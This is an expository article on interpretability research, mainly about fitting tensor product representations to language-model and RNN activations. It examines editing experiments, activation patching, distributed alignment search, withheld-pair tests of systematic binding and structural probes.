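They conclude that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity mostly at the word itself but spreads information about structure over many tokens. After a local change from *spy* to *astronaut*, the vectors for *helped* and *poet* still contain traces of *spy*, but the model makes little use of them. This fits the earlier finding that a full stop's vector can contain a whole sentence even when the model hardly depends on that copy.

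After a local change of role, the adjective's vector places it with the subject, while the later tokens still place it with the object. The drop in accuracy shows that the model uses the later tokens, but not which of them matter or at which layers, because the complete edit changes all of them together.

### Sentence structure or word order

Moving an adjective from the object to the subject also moves it to an earlier position in the sentence. Since bidirectional roles had fitted the sentence tasks nearly as well as grammatical ones, the edits might have worked by changing only the word's position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits such as these:

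- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*.
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* becomes *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*.

In both cases, *popular* moves from fifth to eighth place. In the first, it moves from a phrase modifying the subject to the direct object, and in the second, from the direct object to a phrase modifying the direct object. If GPT-OSS tracked only linear position, the vector that makes the first edit would also make the second. The experiments tested each vector on both sentences in two of the sentence tasks. They covered moves in both directions, with prepositional phrases and relative clauses.

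Vectors applied to the right kind of sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 succeeded at most 7% of the time. The other four, which all involved relative clauses, succeeded 38%, 39%, 53% and 61% of the time. Linear position alone can't explain the large gap between matched and mismatched edits. The four higher rates may arise because GPT-OSS represents sentences with relative clauses partly by linear position, or because the fitted model learned similar vectors for the roles involved. The accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

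### Whether the constituents are really there

Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin raised a deeper objection to TPRs in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). On a classical machine's tape, "A&B" physically contains an "A". They called a part a classical constituent if the whole cannot occur without it. In a TPR, however, the network's units hold only the sum of the constituents' vectors, and no unit or group of units has to hold the vector for cats-as-subject. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't present can't cause anything, and that the constituents of a TPR therefore cannot explain why a network behaves systematically.

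In the worked example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3) is the sum of cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object. It is also the sum of two different pairs, with role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and fillers (2, 4) and (0, 3). The matrix alone therefore gives no reason to prefer *cats* to (2, 4) as a filler.

Editing a constituent can show whether it has effects of its own, which can't be determined from the representation's numbers alone. On a widely held view of causation, one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. By that standard, cats-as-subject has effects of its own if subtracting it and adding fish-as-subject makes the network behave as if the input had contained *fish*. The choice of constituents is also more than the analyst's convention, because the network's later stages fit some decompositions better than others. In the experiment on linear position,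 the two vectors in each pair move an adjective between the same two places, but most of the vectors work only on sentences with the right structure.

Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the edit changes the whole vector, and that the whole vector then causes the output. Similarly, one can describe a single push as the sum of a northward and an eastward force, and cancel the northward part with an opposite push, but this doesn't show that two separate pushes were acting on the object. Both sides predict the same results from edits, so edits cannot settle this dispute.

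They also wanted an explanation of why thought must be systematic, and a network that learns TPRs could have learned something else. The edits don't address this either, but they do refute the claim that the constituents of a TPR make no difference to behaviour, which is the part of the objection that matters most to someone trying to predict or change what a network does.

### Activation patching and patches built from a formula

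Activation patching is a more common intervention. It replaces a representation with one from another input to see how the output changes. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as *the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the*, which the model should complete with *actor*. They ran the model on the same prompt with *linguist* in place of *actor*, copied one token's vector at one layer from the *linguist* run into the *actor* run, and measured how far the answer moved towards *linguist*. Patching the subject noun shifts the answer in the early layers and patching the final token shifts it in the late ones, so the information moves from the noun to the final token across the layers.

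Patching a whole vector shows where information is, but not how the vector encodes it. Patching also requires a second input that already has the desired property. Editing a single constituent doesn't, because the change is calculated from the fitted formula.

Zhang and McCoy combined the two methods. They fitted a TPR at each layer, with roles for subject, verb and object. They then built replacement vectors by adding the predicted difference between *linguist* and *actor* as subject to a real vector, instead of running the model on both prompts. For every layer and each of 14 token positions, they compared the effect of the constructed patch with that of the ordinary one:

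| Model | Correlation | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The correlation is less informative than it looks, because patching has almost no effect at most positions and layers and a large effect at a few. Two methods that produce large effects at the same few positions and layers will have a high correlation even if one is consistently weaker. If every constructed patch had exactly nine-tenths of the effect of the real one, the correlation would be 1.

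The average difference rules out a gap of that size. OLMo has 40 layers, so 14 positions give about 560 comparisons, and an average difference of 0.00098 adds up to about 0.55 in total. Even if only 60 comparisons involved a patch with a large effect and the whole discrepancy fell on those, the two kinds of patch would differ there by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale where 1 normally means a complete change of answer. The two kinds of patch therefore have nearly the same effect even where that effect is large.

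This result is notable for OLMo because the TPR left 36% of the variation in its final full-stop vectors unexplained. The patch depends only on the part of the vector that changes with the subject, and the formula evidently predicts that part well enough for this task.

But the experiment does not test whether the model binds fillers to roles. Only the subject changes, so the subject's role vector is the same in every patch. A lookup table with one vector for linguist-as-subject, another for actor-as-subject and so on would produce identical patches. The result supports the claim that the subject makes a separate, additive contribution to the vector, but it gives no evidence that *linguist* would contribute the same filler vector if it were the object. The edits that move words in GPT-OSS have a similar limitation, since a table with a separate vector for every role-filler pair would also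 allow them.

### Edits that work through dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, makes edits in yet another way. It belongs to a research programme called causal abstraction, which tries to show that a network implements a simpler algorithm. The analyst starts with an algorithm that has an intermediate variable, such as "the subject of the sentence", and looks for the part of the network's vector that plays this role:

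1. Run the network on two inputs and record both vectors.
2. Apply a transformation, called the alignment map, to both vectors. In standard DAS this is a rotation.
3. Replace some coordinates of the first transformed vector with those of the second, and undo the transformation.
4. Check whether the network now gives the output that the algorithm would give if its variable had the second input's value.

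DAS trains the alignment map to maximize the success rate of step 4, called interchange-intervention accuracy. DISCOVER is instead trained only to reproduce the network's vectors, without using the output.

This difference matters because a method that searches for successful edits can find ones that work for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 if the subject is *cats* and −1 if it is *dogs*, but no later stage uses it. The second is 0 for every normal input, but changing it would affect the answer. The network gets the subject through another path.

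Suppose an analyst takes the vector for *dogs*, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of the vector for *cats*, (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is no longer 0. The edit has combined a number that the network ignores with a pathway that is normally dormant, so the analyst would be wrong to conclude that the diagonal stores the subject. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models as well as in constructed examples.

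Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out explanations that everyone considers good. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. Both sides accept that an edit can change the output without revealing how the network normally works, and they disagree mainly about how often this happens.

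A constituent edit is less exposed to this problem. In the two-number example, DISCOVER would learn that changing *dogs* to *cats* adds 2 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The edit would turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0), the answer would stay the same, and the analyst would correctly conclude that the network doesn't use this vector to identify the subject. Errors in the fitted vectors could still activate a dormant pathway, but Zhang and McCoy's comparison of constructed patches with real ones helps detect this. If such errors were activating unusual pathways, the constructed patches would probably have had different effects from the real ones.

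### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Standard DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if nonlinear maps are allowed, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

Two of the assumptions explain roughly why. The first is that different inputs produce different vectors. A sufficiently complicated map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from its vector, computes the value of the algorithm's variable, and writes that value into a chosen coordinate. The second is that for every possible output, some vector makes the network produce it. After the analyst changes the coordinate, the inverse map can return a vector that gives the required output. The network only has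 to supply distinguishable vectors, because the map computes the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to*, where the answer is *Mary*. With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A network can therefore get a perfect score without implementing the algorithm.

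They call the result a dilemma because linear maps may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps make success meaningless, and there is no principled way to choose something in between. However, they also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed. This makes the dilemma somewhat less severe, since the complexity of the map does provide information about what the network has learned.

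Another reply is that linear maps may be adequate for the models that matter most. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some features of these models need several dimensions. Some small networks do represent causal variables non-linearly, including recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The lack of examples in large models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because most researchers have searched with linear methods.

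Constituent edits avoid the extreme form of the problem, in which the edit itself contains the solution to the task, because $W$ is linear, each pair makes a fixed contribution, and the fit never uses the network's outputs. In a network with random weights, such an edit would slightly change an output that was already meaningless.

DISCOVER's flexibility lies mainly in its role scheme, since a TPR with enough roles becomes a lookup table. The schemes for GPT-OSS are far from this extreme; the code task, for example, has 3,771 pair roles for 200,000 training programs. But the more of a task's logic the researchers write into the roles, as they did with the operators in arithmetic, the less a successful edit reveals about how the network itself organises the problem.

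## Testing whether roles and fillers combine systematically

Substitution and editing can't show whether a network builds cats-as-subject from reusable vectors for *cats* and subject, as a TPR does, or stores it as one indivisible feature of the kind that sparse autoencoders are used to find.

Philosophers of language have faced the same problem with people. Russin and colleagues describe Gareth Evans's 1985 example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised 100 separate meanings. Both understand every sentence, so you can't tell them apart through ordinary conversation. Evans suggested introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it in others. In principle, one could also look for the structure in the speaker's internal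 states, as McCoy and colleagues do with networks.

### How a fitted TPR can hide a lookup table

A fitted TPR can itself store each pair as an indivisible feature. Suppose DISCOVER gives *cats* the vector (1, 0) and *dogs* the vector (0, 1), and uses the same two vectors for subject and object. These are one-hot vectors, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The tensor product of *cats* and subject, once flattened, is (1, 0, 0, 0), and that of *cats* and object is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying a one-hot vector by the matrix $W$ picks out one column of $W$:

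$$W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{cats}}\otimes r_{\text{subject}})=w_1, \qquad W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{cats}}\otimes r_{\text{object}})=w_2 .$$

The formula does not relate $w_1$ to $w_2$. Each pair has its own column, and the shared vector for *cats* only helps to find the right column.

This can happen whenever the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers and the role vectors have at least as many as there are roles. The fits to lists of nouns in language models met both conditions, with 300 dimensions for 300 nouns and 100 dimensions for five positions. The fits to the small letter networks narrowly missed both, with 20 dimensions for 26 letters and 20 for 21 roles.

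### Withholding pairs from the fit

To separate the two hypotheses, McCoy and colleagues leave out certain role-filler pairs when they fit the TPR, then test the fitted TPR on inputs that contain those pairs. They still train the target network on all the data, so the test measures how the network encodes pairs it was trained on.

A toy case shows why this works. Suppose every filler and every role is a single number, and a pair contributes their product. DISCOVER has worked out five of the six contributions below:

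| Letter | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | withheld | 5 |

Suppose we know how much the fillers A, B and C each contribute in first and second position, except for C in first position. A and B each contribute twice as much in first position as in second, and C contributes 5 in second position, so we would predict that C contributes 10 in first position. This prediction is correct if the network multiplies fillers by roles. If the network instead stores an arbitrary number for each filler-role pair, the five known contributions don't help predict the sixth.

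In the letter experiments, McCoy and colleagues withheld A from the first position, B from the second, and so on through F from the sixth. They also withheld A from the sixth position counting from the right, B from the fifth, and so on. Without this second restriction, a shorter list could reveal how the network encodes a letter at a given distance from the right. All the test lists had six letters, so both restrictions applied to the same letter in each position.

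Sentences can leak information in a similar way. Even if *doctor* never appears as a subject, it may appear in a phrase after the subject, in a position that subjects occupy in other sentences. A network that partly encodes word order would then contain some information about the withheld pair. For language models, the researchers therefore used rigid templates in which a word's grammatical role and its position always coincide. For example, all sentences in the full-stop experiment had the form *The NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN*. These templates make the test cleaner but cover a narrower range of inputs than the main experiments did.

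### The best score without systematic binding

McCoy and colleagues compare the results with the best accuracy that a fit could reach if the network had no systematic way of combining roles and fillers. Take the list A T C P R F and suppose that A, C and F are in positions withheld from the fit. The fit can place T, P and R, since it has seen them in those positions. That leaves three letters and three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill the gaps and only one is right, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With $n$ withheld pairs, the chance is

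$$\frac{1}{n!}=\frac{1}{n\times(n-1)\times\dots\times 1}.$$

| Withheld pairs in the input | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.042 |

This baseline favors the rival hypothesis because it assumes that the fitted vector still contains information about which letters are left over, whereas an untrained entry in a lookup table might contain none. Withholding a single pair can't provide evidence for systematic binding, because the last letter can be placed by elimination.

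McCoy and colleagues count a network as systematic if its fit beats the baseline for some values of $n$, since noise could explain a shortfall at others. This is a reasonable test of whether any systematic binding exists, but a weak test of how much. With four withheld pairs, a fit that got only a fifth of the lists right would score almost five times the baseline.

### A penalty on unused dimensions

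Even when a network binds roles and fillers systematically, a fitted model with enough capacity to memorise a lookup table may learn the table instead and fail the test. Smaller vectors would prevent this, but vectors that are too small would miss structure in the network. McCoy and colleagues therefore kept the vectors large and added a penalty, $L_{2,1}$ regularisation, that discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions.

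Write the filler vectors as the columns of a matrix $F$ and the role vectors as the columns of a matrix $R$. Each row then corresponds to one dimension. The penalty takes the length of each row and adds up the lengths:

$$L_{2,1}(M)=\sum_{k}\sqrt{\sum_{j}M_{kj}^2}, \qquad \text{loss}=\text{error}+\lambda L_{2,1}(F)+\lambda L_{2,1}(R).$$

A row adds nothing to the penalty only if it is zero for every filler or role, so that the dimension is unused. Because of the square root, making more use of a dimension already in use raises the penalty less than starting to use a new one. One-hot vectors for 300 nouns use 300 rows of length 1, which gives a penalty of 300. If 300 vectors of the same length shared 50 dimensions evenly, each row would have length $\sqrt{6}$ and the penalty would be about 122. The penalty therefore favours shared dimensions, where fitting one noun also constrains the others.

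The penalty doesn't apply to $W$, so shrinking all the filler and role vectors and enlarging $W$ to compensate could, in principle, avoid it. The penalty's effect therefore depends partly on how training proceeds.

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose it, McCoy and colleagues divided the withheld pairs into two groups. In the letter experiments, they picked the value that worked best on lists with B and E in their withheld positions, then ran the final test with A, C, D and F. These are some of the accuracies from the first stage:

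| Target | Withheld pairs | Baseline | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b, lists | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, lists | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-13B, lists | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Copying GRU | 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Interleaving GRU | 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Interleaving bottleneck transformer | 2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
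| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The preprint labels the first three results as sentences, but they must come from lists, because they involve five withheld pairs and the test sentences have only four noun positions. McCoy and colleagues say they chose the penalty using lists and reused it for sentences.

For these lists, the evidence of systematic binding depends entirely on the penalty. This is consistent with the vector sizes, which gave DISCOVER the most room for a lookup table on the lists. The penalty mattered less for the letter networks, and the fits to multi-layer perceptrons, standard transformers and GPT-OSS's three grammar tasks were perfect at this stage without the penalty.

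### Does the penalty find structure or impose it?

The penalty that raises accuracy from 0.00 to 0.86 imposes structure on the fit, but it can't change the target network or the decoder that reads the fitted vector. In the toy table, the penalty would favour a fit that predicts 10 for C in first position, whatever network the other numbers came from. If the network's own value were 7, that prediction would be wrong, and the decoder would probably give the wrong letter. Accuracy of 0.86 on lists where all five nouns are in withheld positions would therefore be very hard to explain if the network's vectors for those noun-position pairs were arbitrary.

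McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning with their encoder that gives each role-filler pair its own random vector, and with another that is explicitly a TPR. They froze both encoders at their random starting values and trained transformer decoders to copy lists from the encoders' outputs. They had to freeze the first encoder because training might have led it to give related pairs related vectors. Both kinds of network copied more than 99% of lists correctly in all ten runs.

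DISCOVER fitted both the TPR encoder and the random encoder well on familiar pairs. On withheld pairs, it still did well with the TPR encoder but failed completely with the random one. Testing on withheld pairs can therefore reveal a difference between encoders that the fit on familiar pairs does not.

These controls don't entirely settle the question about the penalty. McCoy and colleagues don't specify the $\lambda$ they used for them, and both encoders handled short lists of letters, where the penalty matters less than it does for lists of nouns in language models. A closer control would use random vectors for 300 nouns in five positions, with the same large filler and role vectors and the same penalty. An encoder that mixed systematic and random contributions in known proportions would also show how much structure a score such as 0.86 indicates.

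### Which networks pass

In the final test on the letter networks, eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task averaged well above the baseline when lists contained several withheld pairs. Some stayed nearly perfect regardless of the number of withheld pairs, while others varied widely between runs.

The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave letters. This is odd, because its fit had scored a perfect 1.00 without a penalty on the pairs used to choose the penalty. The researchers therefore used no penalty for the final test, which had different letters and up to four withheld pairs. A penalty might have helped, but its absence can't be the whole explanation, because the standard transformers that copy and reverse lists also had no penalty and passed.

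All seven language models passed on both lists and sentences at their middle layers, and most passed at the other layers too. In some cases, the first layer after the embeddings scored at or below the baseline. The models may not yet have organised the information systematically by that layer, or the penalty may have suited it poorly, because McCoy and colleagues chose the penalty using only the middle layers of three models.

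GPT-OSS passed the test on five of its six tasks and failed it on arithmetic. Even with the best penalty, its first-stage arithmetic accuracy with two withheld pairs was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.5. The true baseline is higher, because GPT-OSS only has to give the right answer. The problems have the form $a \times b + c$ or $a + b \times c$, so swapping the two withheld numbers doesn't change the answer if they are the ones multiplied together. With the three possible pairs of numbers equally common, guessing would succeed about 67% of the time.

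Arithmetic is therefore the task that best fits the rival hypothesis. The successful edits to arithmetic problems show that GPT-OSS responds to a separate contribution from each number in its position. But the fit couldn't predict one of these contributions from the others, and we would expect that failure if GPT-OSS stored each pair of number and position separately.

There are less interesting explanations, however. The researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each position, including their negative versions, which left much less to learn from than in the other tasks. In arithmetic, even a small error, such as confusing a 7 with an 8, also usually makes the answer wrong. Repeating the test with only one withheld digit per position would help separate these explanations from a real lack of binding.

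### A second test with withheld pairs

Zhang and McCoy ran a similar experiment on their recurrent networks for copying and reversing number sequences. They withheld one number from each position, such as 2 from the first and 7 from the second, and tested the fits on 5,000 sequences with at least one withheld pair. They list no $L_{2,1}$ penalty among their training settings. The networks were simple recurrent networks (RNNs), GRUs and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another gated design:

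| Task | Network | Substitution accuracy | $R^2$, familiar pairs | $R^2$, withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | RNN | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Copy | LSTM | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Copy | GRU | 0.823 | 0.960 | 0.901 |
| Reverse | RNN | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.824 |
| Reverse | LSTM | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| Reverse | GRU | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.900 |

Zhang and McCoy describe the GRUs and LSTMs as staying above 90%, but the copying GRU reached only 82.3%.

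The average substitution accuracy of 0.94 is about what the $1/n!$ baseline would average if the researchers drew the sequences at random. About 88% of the sequences would then contain exactly one withheld pair, for which the baseline is 1. The RNNs score clearly above the baseline average, but both GRUs fall below it.

Explained variance is better evidence, because identifying the last number by elimination can't raise it. On average, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. It would have fallen by roughly 0.18 if the fit had contained no information about the withheld pairs and had used the average contribution for the position instead.

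When fitting the sentence vectors of their three embedding models, they also withheld seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position. Average $R^2$ was 0.973 on sentences with only familiar noun-position pairs and 0.951 on sentences with withheld pairs. More than half of the sentences with withheld pairs had a withheld subject, and the same number had a withheld object. Such a small drop would be surprising if the fit's estimates of the withheld pairs' contributions were no better than chance, unless the nouns had little effect on the embedding.

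These fits also had enough dimensions for a full lookup table, yet they generalised without a penalty, so having room for a table evidently doesn't force a fit to learn one. It is unclear why the unpenalised fits to lists did so much worse, but their role vectors were much larger and their test was harder, with five withheld pairs in every list and 300 nouns to choose from.

### Compositional vectors without compositional generalisation

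A large literature has found that neural networks often handle new combinations of roles and fillers poorly, though one would expect them to do well if they combined the two systematically. In COGS, a test that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, networks learn to convert English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Linzen also co-wrote the 2026 preprint, which addresses this puzzle.

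COGS withholds role-filler pairs from the network's training, while DISCOVER withholds them only from the analysis. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for the combinations they have encountered.

They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors follow patterns, such as *king* minus *man* plus *woman* coming close to *queen*. Researchers have questioned how well these patterns hold, but the argument depends only on their being possible. Word2vec is a lookup table, so all of its regularity comes from training. If the training text had never contained *queen*, the system could not have learned a suitable vector for it, even though one could calculate that vector from the other three.

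Given this explanation, the withheld-pair test can rule out a table of arbitrary vectors, but not a table that training filled with regular entries. Passing the test shows that the vectors follow a systematic pattern, but not that the network has a general procedure for binding any filler to any role, which Fodor and Pylyshyn believed was necessary to explain systematic thought. In Evans's terms, the speaker's internal states can look compositional even though the speaker fails to understand the new name in other sentences.

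Large language models may do better than the networks in COGS. Russin and colleagues argue that predicting large amounts of text can work as a kind of metalearning, or learning to learn, because a model has to pick up many small patterns from context. They present findings suggesting that this can give language models some ability to generalise to new combinations. However, McCoy and colleagues also cite Lewis and Mitchell's 2025 work on how robustly language models reason by analogy as evidence of poor generalisation. A test like COGS is also hard to run on a language model, because a common noun has almost certainly appeared in its training text as both a subject and an object.

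One could test McCoy and colleagues' explanation directly by training a small network without a particular filler-role pair, fitting a TPR to its vectors for the other pairs, and using the fit to predict the vector for the missing pair. If the decoder gave the right answer from the predicted vector but not from the network's own vector, the problem would lie in the encoder, as their explanation implies. If it failed with both, the problem would probably lie at least partly in the decoder, which would never have learned to use that pair even when it was encoded correctly.

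## Reading structure out with probes and sparse autoencoders

DISCOVER is an encoding method, which starts from the input and tries to rebuild the network's whole vector. Most work on structure in networks instead uses decoding methods, which start from the vector and extract one property of the input, such as the subject of a sentence. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the vector.

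Probes and encoding methods support different conclusions. If a probe can identify the subject of sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain information about the subject in a form that this kind of probe can use. The subject might still account for only a tiny share of the variation in the vectors, and the probe gives no information about the rest. An encoding method gives a formula for the whole vector, and explained variance measures how much of the variation the formula captures.

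The shuffled code from earlier stored AA, AB, BA and BB as 0, 1, 3 and 2. A flexible probe can decode the second letter perfectly by learning that 0 and 3 mean a final A and that 1 and 2 mean a final B, even though the best-fitting TPR with left-to-right roles loses that letter. Successful decoding therefore doesn't establish role-filler structure. Neither successful decoding nor a good encoding fit shows that the network uses the information, because showing that requires editing the representation.

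### Parse trees as distances

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe (2019) was an influential attempt to decode a whole structure. It looks for a sentence's dependency parse in the vectors of its words. Let $d(i,j)$ be the number of links on the path between words $i$ and $j$ in the parse. The probe is a matrix $B$ for which

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(i,j).$$

Training minimises the absolute difference between the distance the probe predicts for two words and their distance in the syntax tree, averaged over all pairs of words (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*). To recover a tree, the analyst connects all the words using the links with the smallest total predicted distance.

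Squared distance suits trees because words can be given vectors whose squared distances equal the number of links between them in the tree. Each link gets its own perpendicular unit vector, and each word's vector is the sum of the link vectors between it and the main verb. In *The spy helped the poet*, using three of the links, *helped* is (0, 0, 0), *spy* is (1, 0, 0), the first *The* is (1, 1, 0) and *poet* is (0, 0, 1). The difference between *The* and *poet* is (1, 1, −1), whose squared length is 3, the number of links between them. This works for every tree because any links that two words share on the way to the verb cancel out when their vectors are subtracted.

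These distances don't encode roles. In both *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats*, the verb is linked to each noun, so a perfect structural probe would show which words are linked but not who chases whom. A later extension, the Polar Probe, adds the direction and type of each link.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe's accuracy depends both on the information in the vector and on what the probe learned in training. For example, a large enough probe trained to label words as nouns or verbs could identify each word from its vector and memorise the word's label. The network would then have contributed only the word's identity.

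In 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The analyst gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear one scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points rather than 5, which makes it much better evidence about the network.

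Selectivity therefore favours simple probes, but a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues described the same trade-off for alignment maps. A random-label control tests only whether a probe has memorised words, and a probe can use other shortcuts. For example, linked words tend to be close together, so a probe can recover much of a parse by linking neighbours.

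Diego-Simón and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in probes of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. In simple sentences such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, separating the subject from the verb by three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the most deeply nested links, trained probes did no better than distances between the raw vectors. But overall the probes were far more accurate than the baselines, and the predictability of the words had little effect on accuracy, so the probes don't seem to rely on familiar word combinations.

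*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored probes on each grammatical relation separately in five models, the largest of which was GPT-J-6B. Probes did best on fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between *burned* and *forgot* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven*. Such links are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries, so rarity doesn't explain the difference. The usual distance between the linked words and the variety of words at the head of the relation predicted most of the variation in scores. None of the results held for a model trained on sentences with shuffled words.

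If a network used one vector for each grammatical relation, whatever the words, we might expect the relation to be equally easy to recover at any distance. The decline with distance fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that position matters more than grammatical role at the full stop. The decline could also reflect a weakness of the probe, which must use the same matrix for every relation.

### A probe built from a fitted TPR

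Unbinding takes a vector and returns a filler, so a fitted TPR already contains a probe for every role. Zhang and McCoy constructed these probes without training them, in three steps:

1. Undo the linear transformation to estimate the TPR: $\mathrm{vec}(\hat{T}) = W^{+}(h-b)$, where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$.
2. Unbind the role of interest: $\hat{f}_j = \hat{T}u_j$.
3. Compare $\hat{f}_j$ with every filler vector and choose the filler with the largest dot product.

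All the scores come from linear operations, so the steps combine into one ordinary linear probe:

$$\text{scores} = F\,(u_j^\top \otimes I)\,W^{+}(h-b),$$

where the rows of $F$ are the filler vectors and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose step 1 recovers the matrix for *cats chase dogs* from the worked example, with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3). Unbinding the subject gives (2, 1). Its dot product is 5 with *cats* = (2, 1) and 3 with *dogs* = (0, 3), so the probe returns *cats*. But differences in the filler vectors' lengths can cause mistakes. If the subject were *fish* = (1, 1), *cats* and *dogs* would each score 3 and *fish* would score 2. Rescaling the filler vectors to equal length gives *fish* the highest score.

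Step 1 is the hardest because, for the small recurrent networks, $W$ maps a 4,096-entry TPR to a vector with only 256 entries (512 for the LSTMs), so $W$ has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy used an approximate inverse that damps the directions in which $W$ is close to zero, and chose the amount of damping using a batch of 128 of the network's vectors. They offer no principled explanation for why this works, but suggest that the fitted TPRs occupy only part of the space available to them.

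Across six copying and reversing networks, 36 constructed probes, one for each of six positions in each network, averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for trained probes. The largest shortfall was in an LSTM, where accuracy was 71.7% with constructed probing and 85.1% with trained probing. On sentence vectors, constructed probes came within 1.6 points of trained ones for EmbeddingGemma and a Qwen3 model, but for ModernBERT the constructed subject probe reached only 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for the trained one.

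In one case, the first number in the LSTM that reverses sequences, the constructed probe scored 75.6% and the trained probe 65.9%. Both probes are linear, so training could have found the better one, but it lasted only five passes through the data and probably stopped too soon. Zhang and McCoy cite the low accuracies on GRUs and LSTMs as evidence that linear probes can't fully recover how these networks store sequences, but establishing that would require longer training.

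They also suggest that the probes for different positions share filler vectors, because all the constructed probes reuse the same ones. But the fits had 64 filler dimensions for a vocabulary of only 20 numbers, so the lookup table described earlier is still possible. Reusing filler vectors is more informative when there are too few dimensions to store every pair separately.

### Tensor product probes on a board game

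In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tried smaller role and filler vectors on OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer introduced by Kenneth Li and colleagues in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as D3 and E3, without being given the board. Placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so working out the position takes more than remembering the moves.

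Earlier researchers had recovered the position with a separate linear probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe chooses between the current player's disc, the opponent's disc and an empty square, which makes 192 directions in total. Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and the three states as fillers. Their tensor product probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state, and a linear map $M$ that turns the network's vector into a small matrix:

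$$\text{score}(s,c)=r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c .$$

This is the same sequence of operations as in Zhang and McCoy's constructed probes, but Lee and colleagues learned the parts from labelled board positions. Theirs is therefore a decoding method. It factorises the directions that extract the board from the vector and doesn't have to account for anything else the vector contains.

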